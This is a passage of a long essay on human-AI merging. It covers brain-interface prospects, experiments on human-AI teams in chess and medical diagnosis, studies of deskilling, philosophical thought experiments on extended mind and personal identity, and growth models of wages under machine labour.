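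Merge Labs has not said how it would get the proteins, which are supposed to solve the problem of speed, into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely route. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The ultrasound hardware must also become smaller and more powerful, and the first version might still sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain. When it launched, the company announced no animal test that combined the proteins with ultrasound. Alex Blania, another founder, said the work would probably take many years.

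## Experiments on people working together with AI

A high-capacity link to the brain may be many decades away, but people already think with machines in the loosest sense when they type a question and read the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether such a tool could be part of its user's mind. Experiments can measure how it affects performance, and so test Kurzweil's claim that people who merge with machines will stay in the lead. If he is right, a person working with a machine should still do better than the machine alone, even once the machine is better than the person.

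Augmentation, in which a person does better with an AI than without it, is easy to confuse with human-AI synergy, in which the pair does better than either would alone. If a doctor diagnoses 60 per cent of cases correctly without an AI and 70 per cent with it, the AI has augmented the doctor. But if the AI alone would have got 80 per cent right, there is no synergy, because the doctor has made the outcome worse. Only synergy would keep people who work with AI ahead of AI working alone.

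### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working together with AI. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls beating Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess in 1998. A month later, when both used computers, they drew 3–3 because the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

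In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Human-computer teams dominated even the strongest computers, and the winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once. They were skilled at getting the computers to analyze the right positions deeply, and Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with a computer could matter more than talent at chess.

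The teams' lead may have been narrower than this suggests. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a strong 2013 chess program to compare the moves from eight freestyle events held between 2005 and 2008 with those from games that computers played alone in the same years. Freestyle teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choices. However, their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the computers, some of which had more time to choose their moves.

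Over the next few years, the human contribution shrank. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what people had contributed: steering the search, managing the clock, setting traps in the opening, and noticing where two programs gave different answers so that both could analyze the position again. Most of these become less useful as programs improve. Around 2008, the best human-computer teams beat programs playing alone at ninety minutes a game. By 2013, some players on a computer-chess forum thought people added nothing at that speed, though they still helped when each move could take a day. In 2024, Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that a program was now also choosing which engine to trust.

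Human players remained useful alongside computers longest in correspondence chess, which allows computers and gives players days for each move. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses, while Jon Edwards won the thirty-second with +2. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits that one of his wins came from a clerical error, and he attributes his low score to the neural-network engines that had spread over the previous two years. In one game, his long-term plan lay beyond the computers' horizon, but it needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules.

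The thirty-third final ended in August 2025. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games were won only because one of the players had died, and ten people shared the title. The draws don't prove that the players contributed nothing, because perfect chess is probably a draw, and once every team plays almost perfectly, a little extra skill no longer wins games, but a contribution that never changes the result won't keep anybody in the lead.

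avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passes on a prediction by the essayist Gwern Branwen that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years before the human becomes a liability. Chess took somewhat longer, since sixteen years passed between Deep Blue's victory and Cowen's first report. One reader objected that a game with fixed options and complete information says little about other human work. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalized from it either. That is fair, and it means the case has to rest on experiments with other tasks.

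### The average experiment

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different tasks and scores, so the analysis converts each result to a common scale:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better partner) / standard deviation

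Across 370 comparisons, pairs of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy. The pairs did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation.

When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Both patterns appear in one set of experiments that used the same method for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the machine. If that is right, a pair is most likely to outperform both partners where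 the machine has not yet become better than the person, which is the opposite of what Kurzweil's argument requires.

Choosing the better partner after seeing the results makes the test slightly too hard. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in a small experiment, and the pair then has to beat a lucky score. This would exaggerate the average loss, though it matters less when one partner is much better.

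Most of those experiments used older systems that classify or predict. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read the papers and extract the numbers. The results were much the same. Pairs beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53 but fell short of whichever partner did better alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. The agents found 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, but only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, can't show whether the person helped the machine or held it back. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

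### Where the doctors lost accuracy

Medical trials show most clearly what goes wrong when people work with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through difficult cases with either GPT-4 or their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

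Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the doctors had lacked practice with chatbots, and built a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate on a diagnosis. They tested it in two forms, with the AI giving either the first or the second opinion. Doctors scored 82 and 85 per cent with the two forms and 75 per cent with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90 per cent.

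With a newer model, doctors gained more from AI help but still scored well below the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, a series of complex written cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. The group working alone got 37.2 per cent right. The other group answered, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise, and its final score was 57.5 per cent. GPT-5 alone got 77.1 per cent.

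Most of the visible loss came from doctors rejecting good advice. In 178 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of those answers and left 93 wrong. Of 69 correct first answers, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The published percentages imply about 270 answers in this group. Accepting the right suggestion in all 93 cases would have raised the group's accuracy to roughly 92 per cent, well above GPT-5's own score, so synergy was possible.

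The group got only 25.4 per cent of its answers right before it saw any suggestions, much worse than the doctors who worked alone. Perhaps people try less hard when they know that help is coming, although the difference might also be due to chance. GPT-5 therefore probably accounts for only part of the group's improvement from 25.4 to 57.5 per cent.

### Knowing when the machine is right

A little algebra shows what synergy demands when a person has the final say. Let B be the number of cases that both partners get right, M the number that only the machine gets right, and D the number that only the doctor gets right. The doctor adopts the machine's answer in a fraction r of the M cases, and sticks to the right answer in a fraction s of the D cases. If the doctor changes nothing when both agree, then

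correct answers by the pair = B + rM + sD

The machine alone gets B + M, so the pair does better only if

sD > (1 − r)M

In words, the doctor has to rescue more cases than he or she spoils by ignoring good advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to fill in these numbers. Forty-six dermatologists each answered 16 questions, saw the answer from an AI system called CORA with its sources, and could then change their minds, making 736 decisions in total. Only CORA was right in 171 of these, and only the doctor in 48. Doctors adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (r = 0.64) and kept their own in 31 of the 48 (s = 0.65). They rescued 31 answers that CORA got wrong and missed 61 that it got right. They also abandoned six correct answers that CORA had supported. Doctors were right 521 times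 before seeing CORA's answers and 608 times (82.6 per cent) afterwards. By these counts, CORA alone was right 644 times.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 83% | 88% (calculated) |

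The first two rows give scores for the quality of the reasoning, and the last two give the share of correct answers.

The dermatologists could have reached 94 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's. They seem to have trusted CORA more when a source appeared to support its answer, which often helped them but sometimes misled them. When CORA was right, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if none of its sources seemed to support it, and 77 per cent if one did. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they resisted it in 23 of 25 cases without an apparently supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 with one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice. This lowered the clinicians' accuracy even when the system displayed a visual explanation.

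People who know less may defer to AI too readily. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small trial in which student teams handled simulated emergencies. Members of teams with a chatbot talked to one another less and often left the decision to it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the chatbot chose the wrong answer.

It is less clear why the specialists resisted. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, points out that Goh and colleagues offered two possible explanations, poor prompting and attachment to a first impression, but tested neither. Doctors also have good reason to be cautious outside an experiment, because they are responsible for the result and the machine may be working from an incomplete record.

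The condition for synergy also becomes harder to meet as machines improve, because M grows and D shrinks. With the dermatologists' numbers, ignoring the six stray errors, the doctors would have needed to accept about 82 per cent of CORA's good corrections to beat it. If a better machine were right alone in 200 cases and the doctors were right alone in 10, they would need to accept 97 per cent, which would mean deferring nearly always while still recognizing the rare exception.

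All four trials used written questions or case summaries. A hospital doctor also has to question a frightened patient, examine an abdomen and notice when a test result belongs to somebody else. When the AI worked alone, it did none of this, so its higher scores don't show that it could run a clinic.

### Where people still add something

Division of labour is the most promising exception. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI both attempted the whole task, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, and these gave a positive but very uncertain result. In the 2026 analysis, pairs with some division of labour came significantly closer to synergy, or achieved more of it, than pairs without. The choice of tasks might explain this difference, since researchers who divide up a task may also choose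 tasks that divide well.

Creative work may suit human-AI pairs better than decisions. In the 2024 analysis, the effect size g averaged −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not. Someone writing a report can supply the idea and leave the routine passages to the machine, but a multiple-choice question can't be divided this way. These results come from AI systems of 2023 and earlier, which left more room for human ideas to help.

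People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and finds that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people can't learn when to trust the AI. Studies that gave both explanations and feedback tended to show synergy, while those that gave only explanations tended to show losses. This comparison is between different studies, so the result needs a proper trial before anyone relies on it.

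Weaker performers usually gain the most. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that AI support in stroke treatment raised the share of correct decisions from 60 to 85 per cent among non-specialists and from 67 to 83 per cent among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no significant gain. Such support could greatly help a non-specialist working at night in a small hospital. But here, as with Kasparov and Topalov, the machine narrowed the gap between people more than it improved the best performers.

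AI assistance can also improve people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), 991 people forecast real events, and those who could consult a capable language model were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates also helped, so part of the benefit may have come from thinking the question through with any assistant.

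Speed matters as well as accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomized study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials as accurately as people working by hand, and in much less time. However, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors making treatment decisions scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

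### Whether users lose their own ability

The long-term value of a person working with AI also depends on how the AI affects that person's own skills. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than a control group with only books and notes, but scored 17 per cent lower than that group in a later exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. These students did 127 per cent better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam, so the harm depended on the tool's design.

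Adults learning on the job show the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who coded by hand. Some who asked the assistant to explain things kept most of what they learned.

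These people had never acquired the skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lose a skill they already have, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomized trial, and changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the difference appeared within a few months.

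*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is the best-known study and also among the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and 15 of its 18 members had trouble quoting from an essay they had just finished. Critics objected to the small sample, and especially to the final session, in which only 18 people switched conditions. Weaker connectivity during an easier task may just mean less effort, which isn't evidence of lasting decline.

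People also misjudge how much an AI is helping. METR's first trial with software developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks, which 16 experienced programmers carried out in projects they knew well. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster. They were 19 per cent slower with the tools, but afterwards still believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

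METR has since revised this picture with a follow-up, reported in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the follow-up had probably missed much of the benefit, because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI was likely to help most with those tasks. Their reluctance doesn't prove that they had lost skill, but it does show how quickly people can become unwilling to work without a tool, and how soon researchers may run out of volunteers for the comparison.

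### What a closer link might change

In all these experiments, people received the AI's contribution by sight or hearing. A direct link to the brain might work differently, and no trial has tested one. But the results weaken Musk's argument that people fall behind because their connection to machines is too slow. In all 93 cases in the kidney trial where the doctor's diagnosis stayed wrong, the doctor had already received the right one. A faster connection would have delivered it sooner but given the doctor no better reason to believe it.

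Long experience might help more. Most participants in these trials spent an hour or two with an unfamiliar system, while T15, the man with ALS, used his speech implant for thousands of hours. Someone who used an AI for years, and regularly found out when it had been wrong, might learn to judge it much better than the dermatologists could after 16 questions.

Kurzweil's version would go further, because the machine would help form a thought before the person had anything to accept or reject. This could remove the stubbornness that made the kidney specialists miss so many correct answers, but also their chance to catch a mistake, since a wrong idea from the cloud might feel like any other idea and come without a source to check. In the algebra above, a person who always goes along with the machine has r = 1 and s = 0, so the pair gets B + M answers right, the same number as the machine alone.

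## Thought experiments on whether a merged person is still the same person

If a machine helps form a thought before anyone has accepted or rejected it, the thought might belong to the person, to the machine, or to a new mind made of both. Measurements can't settle which, because the merged person would probably call the thought their own whichever was true. Philosophers use imaginary cases instead, including a well-known one in which the only technology is a pencil and a notebook.

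### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that some people's minds already include objects outside their heads. (They listed their names in order of how strongly they believed this, so Andy Clark came first.)

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player judges whether a falling block will fit a gap. Rotating the block mentally takes about a second. Choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often do this to find out whether the block fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers say the button's work should count too, because it is the same work and differs only in where it happens.

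Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, and they think the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. A twin with a brain identical to Otto's but "51st Street" in his notebook would have a different belief and would walk to the wrong place.

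The notebook has four features that make it a good candidate for part of Otto's mind:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last of their conditions is necessary, and none of the conditions requires a fast connection. They imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a slow link to the rest of her mind, and say that she still knows where the museum is. If they are right, the bandwidth Musk discusses does not determine whether a person and a machine form one mind, and a slow link is enough if the person can rely on it.

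For many people, the address book in a phone has all four features. They saved the numbers themselves, carry the phone everywhere and call without wondering whether a number is correct. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably lack several of them, except for someone unusually trusting and reliant on computers.

A chatbot is always available, but it composes its answers afresh, so the user cannot have accepted them earlier. The kidney specialists who rejected GPT-5's correct diagnoses were not treating it as their own memory. A user who accepted every answer automatically would come closer to forming one mind with the chatbot, but this would be unwise, because the user would also adopt all its mistakes. By this test, a chatbot is not part of a careful user's mind. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning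 Contexts*, warn that such tools may replace students' own thinking.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can affect a mind constantly without being part of it. When a mathematician uses a pencil, the pencil doesn't think that two and two make four. They also hold that thinking requires states with a meaning of their own. The marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed how to read them, while the meaning of Inga's memories doesn't depend on any such agreement. Many who reject the extended mind prefer what *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on the environment but that tools are not literally parts of the mind.

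The pencil is a poor comparison to Otto's notebook because Clark and Chalmers rely on the role the notebook plays, not on mere contact. The point about meaning is harder to answer, and it also applies to devices inside the skull. An implanted chip that stored text for its owner to read would be no different from a notebook in this respect. If Adams and Aizawa are right, whether a device is part of a mind depends on how it works, not on whether it is implanted. Even Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences, unlike beliefs, may depend on the brain alone.

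Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether a language model could have an extended mind of its own. They built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by combining an OpenAI model with a searchable store of 58 of his publications. Digital Andy looks things up, as Otto does, but a separate program starts each search, picks out the passages and passes them to the model. Otto opens his notebook himself, because he wants to get to the museum. One could therefore just as well call the model part of the program's extended mind. Smart, the lead author, thinks this counts against treating Digital Andy as an extended mind, though not all his co-authors agree on how much it matters. Models that can start their own searches are more like Otto.

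The same distinction applies to people. Someone who consults a chatbot may be extending their own mind. If an automated system runs a project and occasionally prompts a person for an opinion, the person's role is closer to the notebook's.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) considers what would happen if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. He argues that the person's qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red or the pain of a headache, would stay the same as long as the chips preserved the brain's functional organization. That organization consists of the brain's parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on signals from outside.

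He supposes the opposite and works out the consequences:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain could have the same functional organization but no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could in principle get from the person to the copy by replacing a few neurons at a time. The organization stays the same at every step, and so does the behaviour.
3. Somewhere along the way experience disappears, either suddenly or gradually.
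4. A sudden disappearance is implausible. Replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. If experience fades gradually, someone halfway along has only faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing, but he sees pale pink and feels a mild twinge.
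6. Joe reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. This is also implausible, because conscious beings who reason normally can generally tell what they feel.
7. The supposition is therefore probably false, and the silicon copy is conscious.

Chalmers accepts that Joe is logically possible and argues only that Joe is very unlikely to exist in our world. Some blind people insist that they can see, but Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

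The argument does not settle whether the copy's experiences are the same as the person's. Suppose the copy saw blue where the person saw red. If surgeons replaced the brain in ten equal stages, at least one stage would have to change the colour noticeably. Chalmers imagines installing the chips for that stage as a backup, with a switch between them and the original tissue. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe than Joe's case that the person could stare at the apple and notice nothing, as would happen because the brain's organization would be the same in both positions.

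Both cases rely on the principle that people notice large changes in their own experience, and all the evidence for that principle comes from beings made of neurons. Carrying out the operation wouldn't provide better evidence, because Chalmers says we already know that the patient would report no change, and a sceptic would expect the same report from a patient whose experience had faded.

### Searle's patient and the case for living tissue

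John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), imagined the operation from the patient's side. As silicon replaces more of his brain, the patient goes blind. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but hears his own voice say, out of his control, that he sees a red object. Unlike Joe, he knows that his experience is shrinking to nothing while his behaviour stays normal.

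Chalmers replies that the patient's horror is a new state of mind, so something in his brain ought to correspond to it. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips. The horror would have to be independent of the brain. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks beliefs depend on what the brain does.

Searle also suggested that the operation might leave the patient paralysed. Chalmers sets this aside because it would mean the chips had failed to preserve the brain's organization. That is fair in an argument about a principle, but a real patient would have good reason to worry about paralysis, because neuroscientists don't know which details of a neuron a chip would have to reproduce.

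Some of those details may be specific to living things. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he doubts that computation is enough. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* illustrates Seth's view with the way neurons interact with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive. A complete simulation of the brain would have to include that chemistry.

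If Seth is right, a chip that only passed on electrical signals would not do a neuron's job, so Chalmers' argument would not apply to it. Chalmers' principle also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make a chip that does that job. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to support the organization that consciousness needs. But Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build those properties into a device that isn't alive.

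Even if Chalmers is right, his argument doesn't show that someone who merged with machines as Kurzweil proposes would still be the same person. It covers replacement parts that preserve the brain's organization, but Kurzweil wants to add millions of times as much capacity, which would change that organization. It also concerns whether the resulting being is conscious, and a being can be conscious without being the same person who had the surgery.

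### The person as a pattern

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information, which can continue in another material. In the 2001 essay, he compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past the rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water is always new. In his 2002 talk, he called death a tragedy because it destroys all the information in a person, so on this view a good enough backup could save someone's life.

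Copies are a problem for the pattern view. Kurzweil calls a copy made while the original is still alive "You 2". You 2 has the same pattern, so it should be the same person, but the original feels nothing when You 2 stubs a toe. If another copy, You 3, were also the same person as the original, then You 2 and You 3 would be the same person as each other, even if they lived in different cities and never met.

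Kurzweil accepts that the original does not become You 2, and he recognizes that this makes gradual replacement puzzling. Each small operation seems to leave the patient alive, yet the final result could be exactly like You 2. Either gradual replacement also ends the original person, but slowly, or survival depends on how the change happens as well as on the pattern. The second option is more believable, but it means that a person is more than a pattern.

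In his 2024 book, Kurzweil considers another possible answer, that our consciousness "may somehow encompass all copies" of the information that defines us. But when the original closes his eyes, he doesn't see what the copy sees, so it is unclear what the two would share. According to a Cato Institute review, Kurzweil treats consciousness as a fundamental force that complex information processing awakens, and thinks we would have no ethical basis for dismissing an AI that said it was conscious. These views are reasons to treat You 2 as conscious, but they don't give the original a reason to expect to wake up as You 2.

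### Whether the person survives, and whether that matters

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI could end the person who chose it. She suggests that a defender of the pattern view could deal with copies by requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Gradual replacement might meet this requirement, but sending a brain scan to a computer would not.

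Her other objection is that if a person is a pattern, a large enough change to the pattern ends the person, and enhancement is meant to change it. Anyone who holds the pattern view therefore has to say which changes a person can survive, and nobody has a convincing rule. Someone who buys a better memory, faster reasoning and new tastes may be replaced by a different person. If the added parts can't support consciousness, replacing enough of the brain with them would leave no conscious person.

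Ordinary life also changes people a great deal. A woman of sixty may share few opinions with the girl she was at ten, yet we don't think the girl died. Schneider's argument therefore shows only that we can't assume a person would survive merging just because the changes come in small steps, not that merging would be fatal.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival in this strict sense is not what people should care about. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with that person's memories and character. The original can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. But if only one transplant had worked, we would have said that the person survived, and a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit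 concluded that what matters is the psychological link of memories, intentions, beliefs and character between the earlier and the later person. On this view, someone whose body was destroyed during the scan and who continued only as You 2 would lose little of importance. Parfit admitted that he found this hard to keep believing.

Parfit's view removes the objection about copies but leaves the one about enhancement, because psychological links can weaken. Suppose each year's expansion preserves 95 per cent of the person's existing memories, values and plans. After ten years, 60 per cent of the original ones remain, and after forty years only 13 per cent. Parfit calls a person strongly connected to a later self if at least half as many direct links hold between them as normally hold from one day to the next. At this rate, the strong connection ends in the fourteenth year. But if each expansion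 only adds to the mind and removes nothing, every link survives, so on Parfit's view growth alone does no harm, however large the mind becomes.

### The dilution problem

Growth can still leave the original person with little influence. Suppose the biological and machine parts of a merged mind begin at the same size, and the machine part doubles every year while the biological part stays the same. After t years

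biological share = 1 / (1 + 2^t)

| Years after merging | Machine part (biological part = 1) | Biological share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 million | about one in a million |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about one in a trillion |

The last row matches the share that Kurzweil mentioned in 2002. If the machine part doubled every sixteen months instead, reaching that share would take about 53 years.

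A small part can still direct a much larger one. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, weighs about 4 grams in a brain of about 1,400 grams. It helps to produce hunger and thirst, and the rest of the brain works out how to satisfy them. The biological part of a merged mind might likewise supply the wants while the machine part worked out how to meet them. This is the best reply to the dilution problem, but hunger is an easy want to check, since people can tell when they have eaten enough. It is much harder for them to tell whether a complicated plan for a career or a company serves what they wanted.

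Suppose that for every judgement the biological part makes, it can also check one made by the machine part. Suppose too that the machine part doubles in size every year and makes judgements in proportion to its size. At first the person can check all of the machine part's judgements, but after ten years they can check only one in 1,024. The machine part could select the most important ones for checking, but then its own judgement would determine which ones the person saw.

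The wants may not stay biological either. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) uses "midtended" for cases where the AI takes part in forming a person's intention, which fall between carrying out one's own intention and extending one's thinking with a tool. For example, someone starts an email to decline an invitation, sees a suggested sentence that accepts it warmly, and decides it would be nice to go. Because the suggestion appeared on a screen, they can at least look back and see where the idea came from.

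In a series of lectures in Lisbon, Schneider (2024) argued that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain network. She warned that AI services from different companies may organize themselves into larger systems that are opaque and hard to control. A person inside such a system could feel fully in charge of their thoughts while the system determined which questions reached them.

In his 2006 essay, Kurzweil answers that the machine part is human too because human civilization made it. But that doesn't make it part of the particular person who merged with it. If surgeons connected someone's brain to those of a thousand strangers, every part of the result would be human, and the strangers' goals could still outweigh that person's. A common origin doesn't guarantee common goals either, since teenagers often want different things from their parents. Kurzweil also writes in the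 essay that putting AI into our biology will make us more "machine" than "human", so he sometimes uses "human" to describe where a thing came from and sometimes what it is made of.

He could give a better answer by appealing to how the machine part develops. If it learned from one person's memories and choices, and that person corrected it for years, much of its content would be there because the person had accepted it, like the addresses in Otto's notebook. A general-purpose model rented from a company would not have that history. But because the machine part doubles every year, the person would have little time to train it. Between the ninth year and the tenth, it grows from 512 to 1,024, gaining about as much as the whole merged mind contained before. The biological part, still at 1, could not train all of that itself. The older machine part would have to do most of the training, and the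 new capacity would learn the person's values only as well as the older part had understood them.

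## Economic models and early data on a mostly nonbiological workforce

People would still need an income whether or not they merged with machines. Most people now live on wages, which employers pay because production needs labour and nobody can manufacture more workers. A haulage firm can buy another truck, but the truck needs a driver, so buying capital (equipment, buildings and software) usually makes labour more valuable. This would no longer hold if machines could do every task and firms could copy them at will. Firms could then buy more labour just as they buy trucks, and its price would depend on what the machines cost to make.

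Economists who start from this mechanism reach very different conclusions about wages, which collapse in some models and level off or rise sharply in others.

### When machines replace the people they used to help

Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapted a standard growth model in which output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent. Hanson changes the model by writing L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a person.

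Nobody builds such machines while they cost more than they could earn, so U is zero. The competitive wage is what one more worker adds to output, αY/H, so better computers raise wages by raising output per person. Once intelligent machines are cheap enough, investors build them until a machine's earnings just cover its cost. A person who does the same work earns the same amount, so wages then fall as fast as the price of computers.

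Hanson works through an example in which computer prices halve every two years. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before intelligent machines and by 45 per cent a year with them, doubling every 18 months. After ten years output is about 90 times as large, but a wage of $40,000 has halved five times, to $1,250. Wages fall because machine workers multiply faster than the factories and other capital they work with, so each additional worker adds less. People who own a constant fraction of the capital still get richer.

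Some customers may prefer to be served by a person, and even a modest preference is enough to reverse the result for wages. If labour that only people can do keeps an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of labour's original 0.25, wages rise along with output, which in this case doubles every 27 months.

Hanson also considers an economy with many kinds of job, where people's advantage over computers varies by job. Computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people move to the rest. The wage equals what a computer earns multiplied by people's smallest advantage in any job they still do. Suppose a computer's earnings halve every two years. If that smallest advantage triples over the same period as people change jobs, wages rise by half. If it grows by only half, wages fall by a quarter. Once people are left with only the job where their advantage is greatest, they can't move again, and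 wages halve every two years along with computers' earnings.

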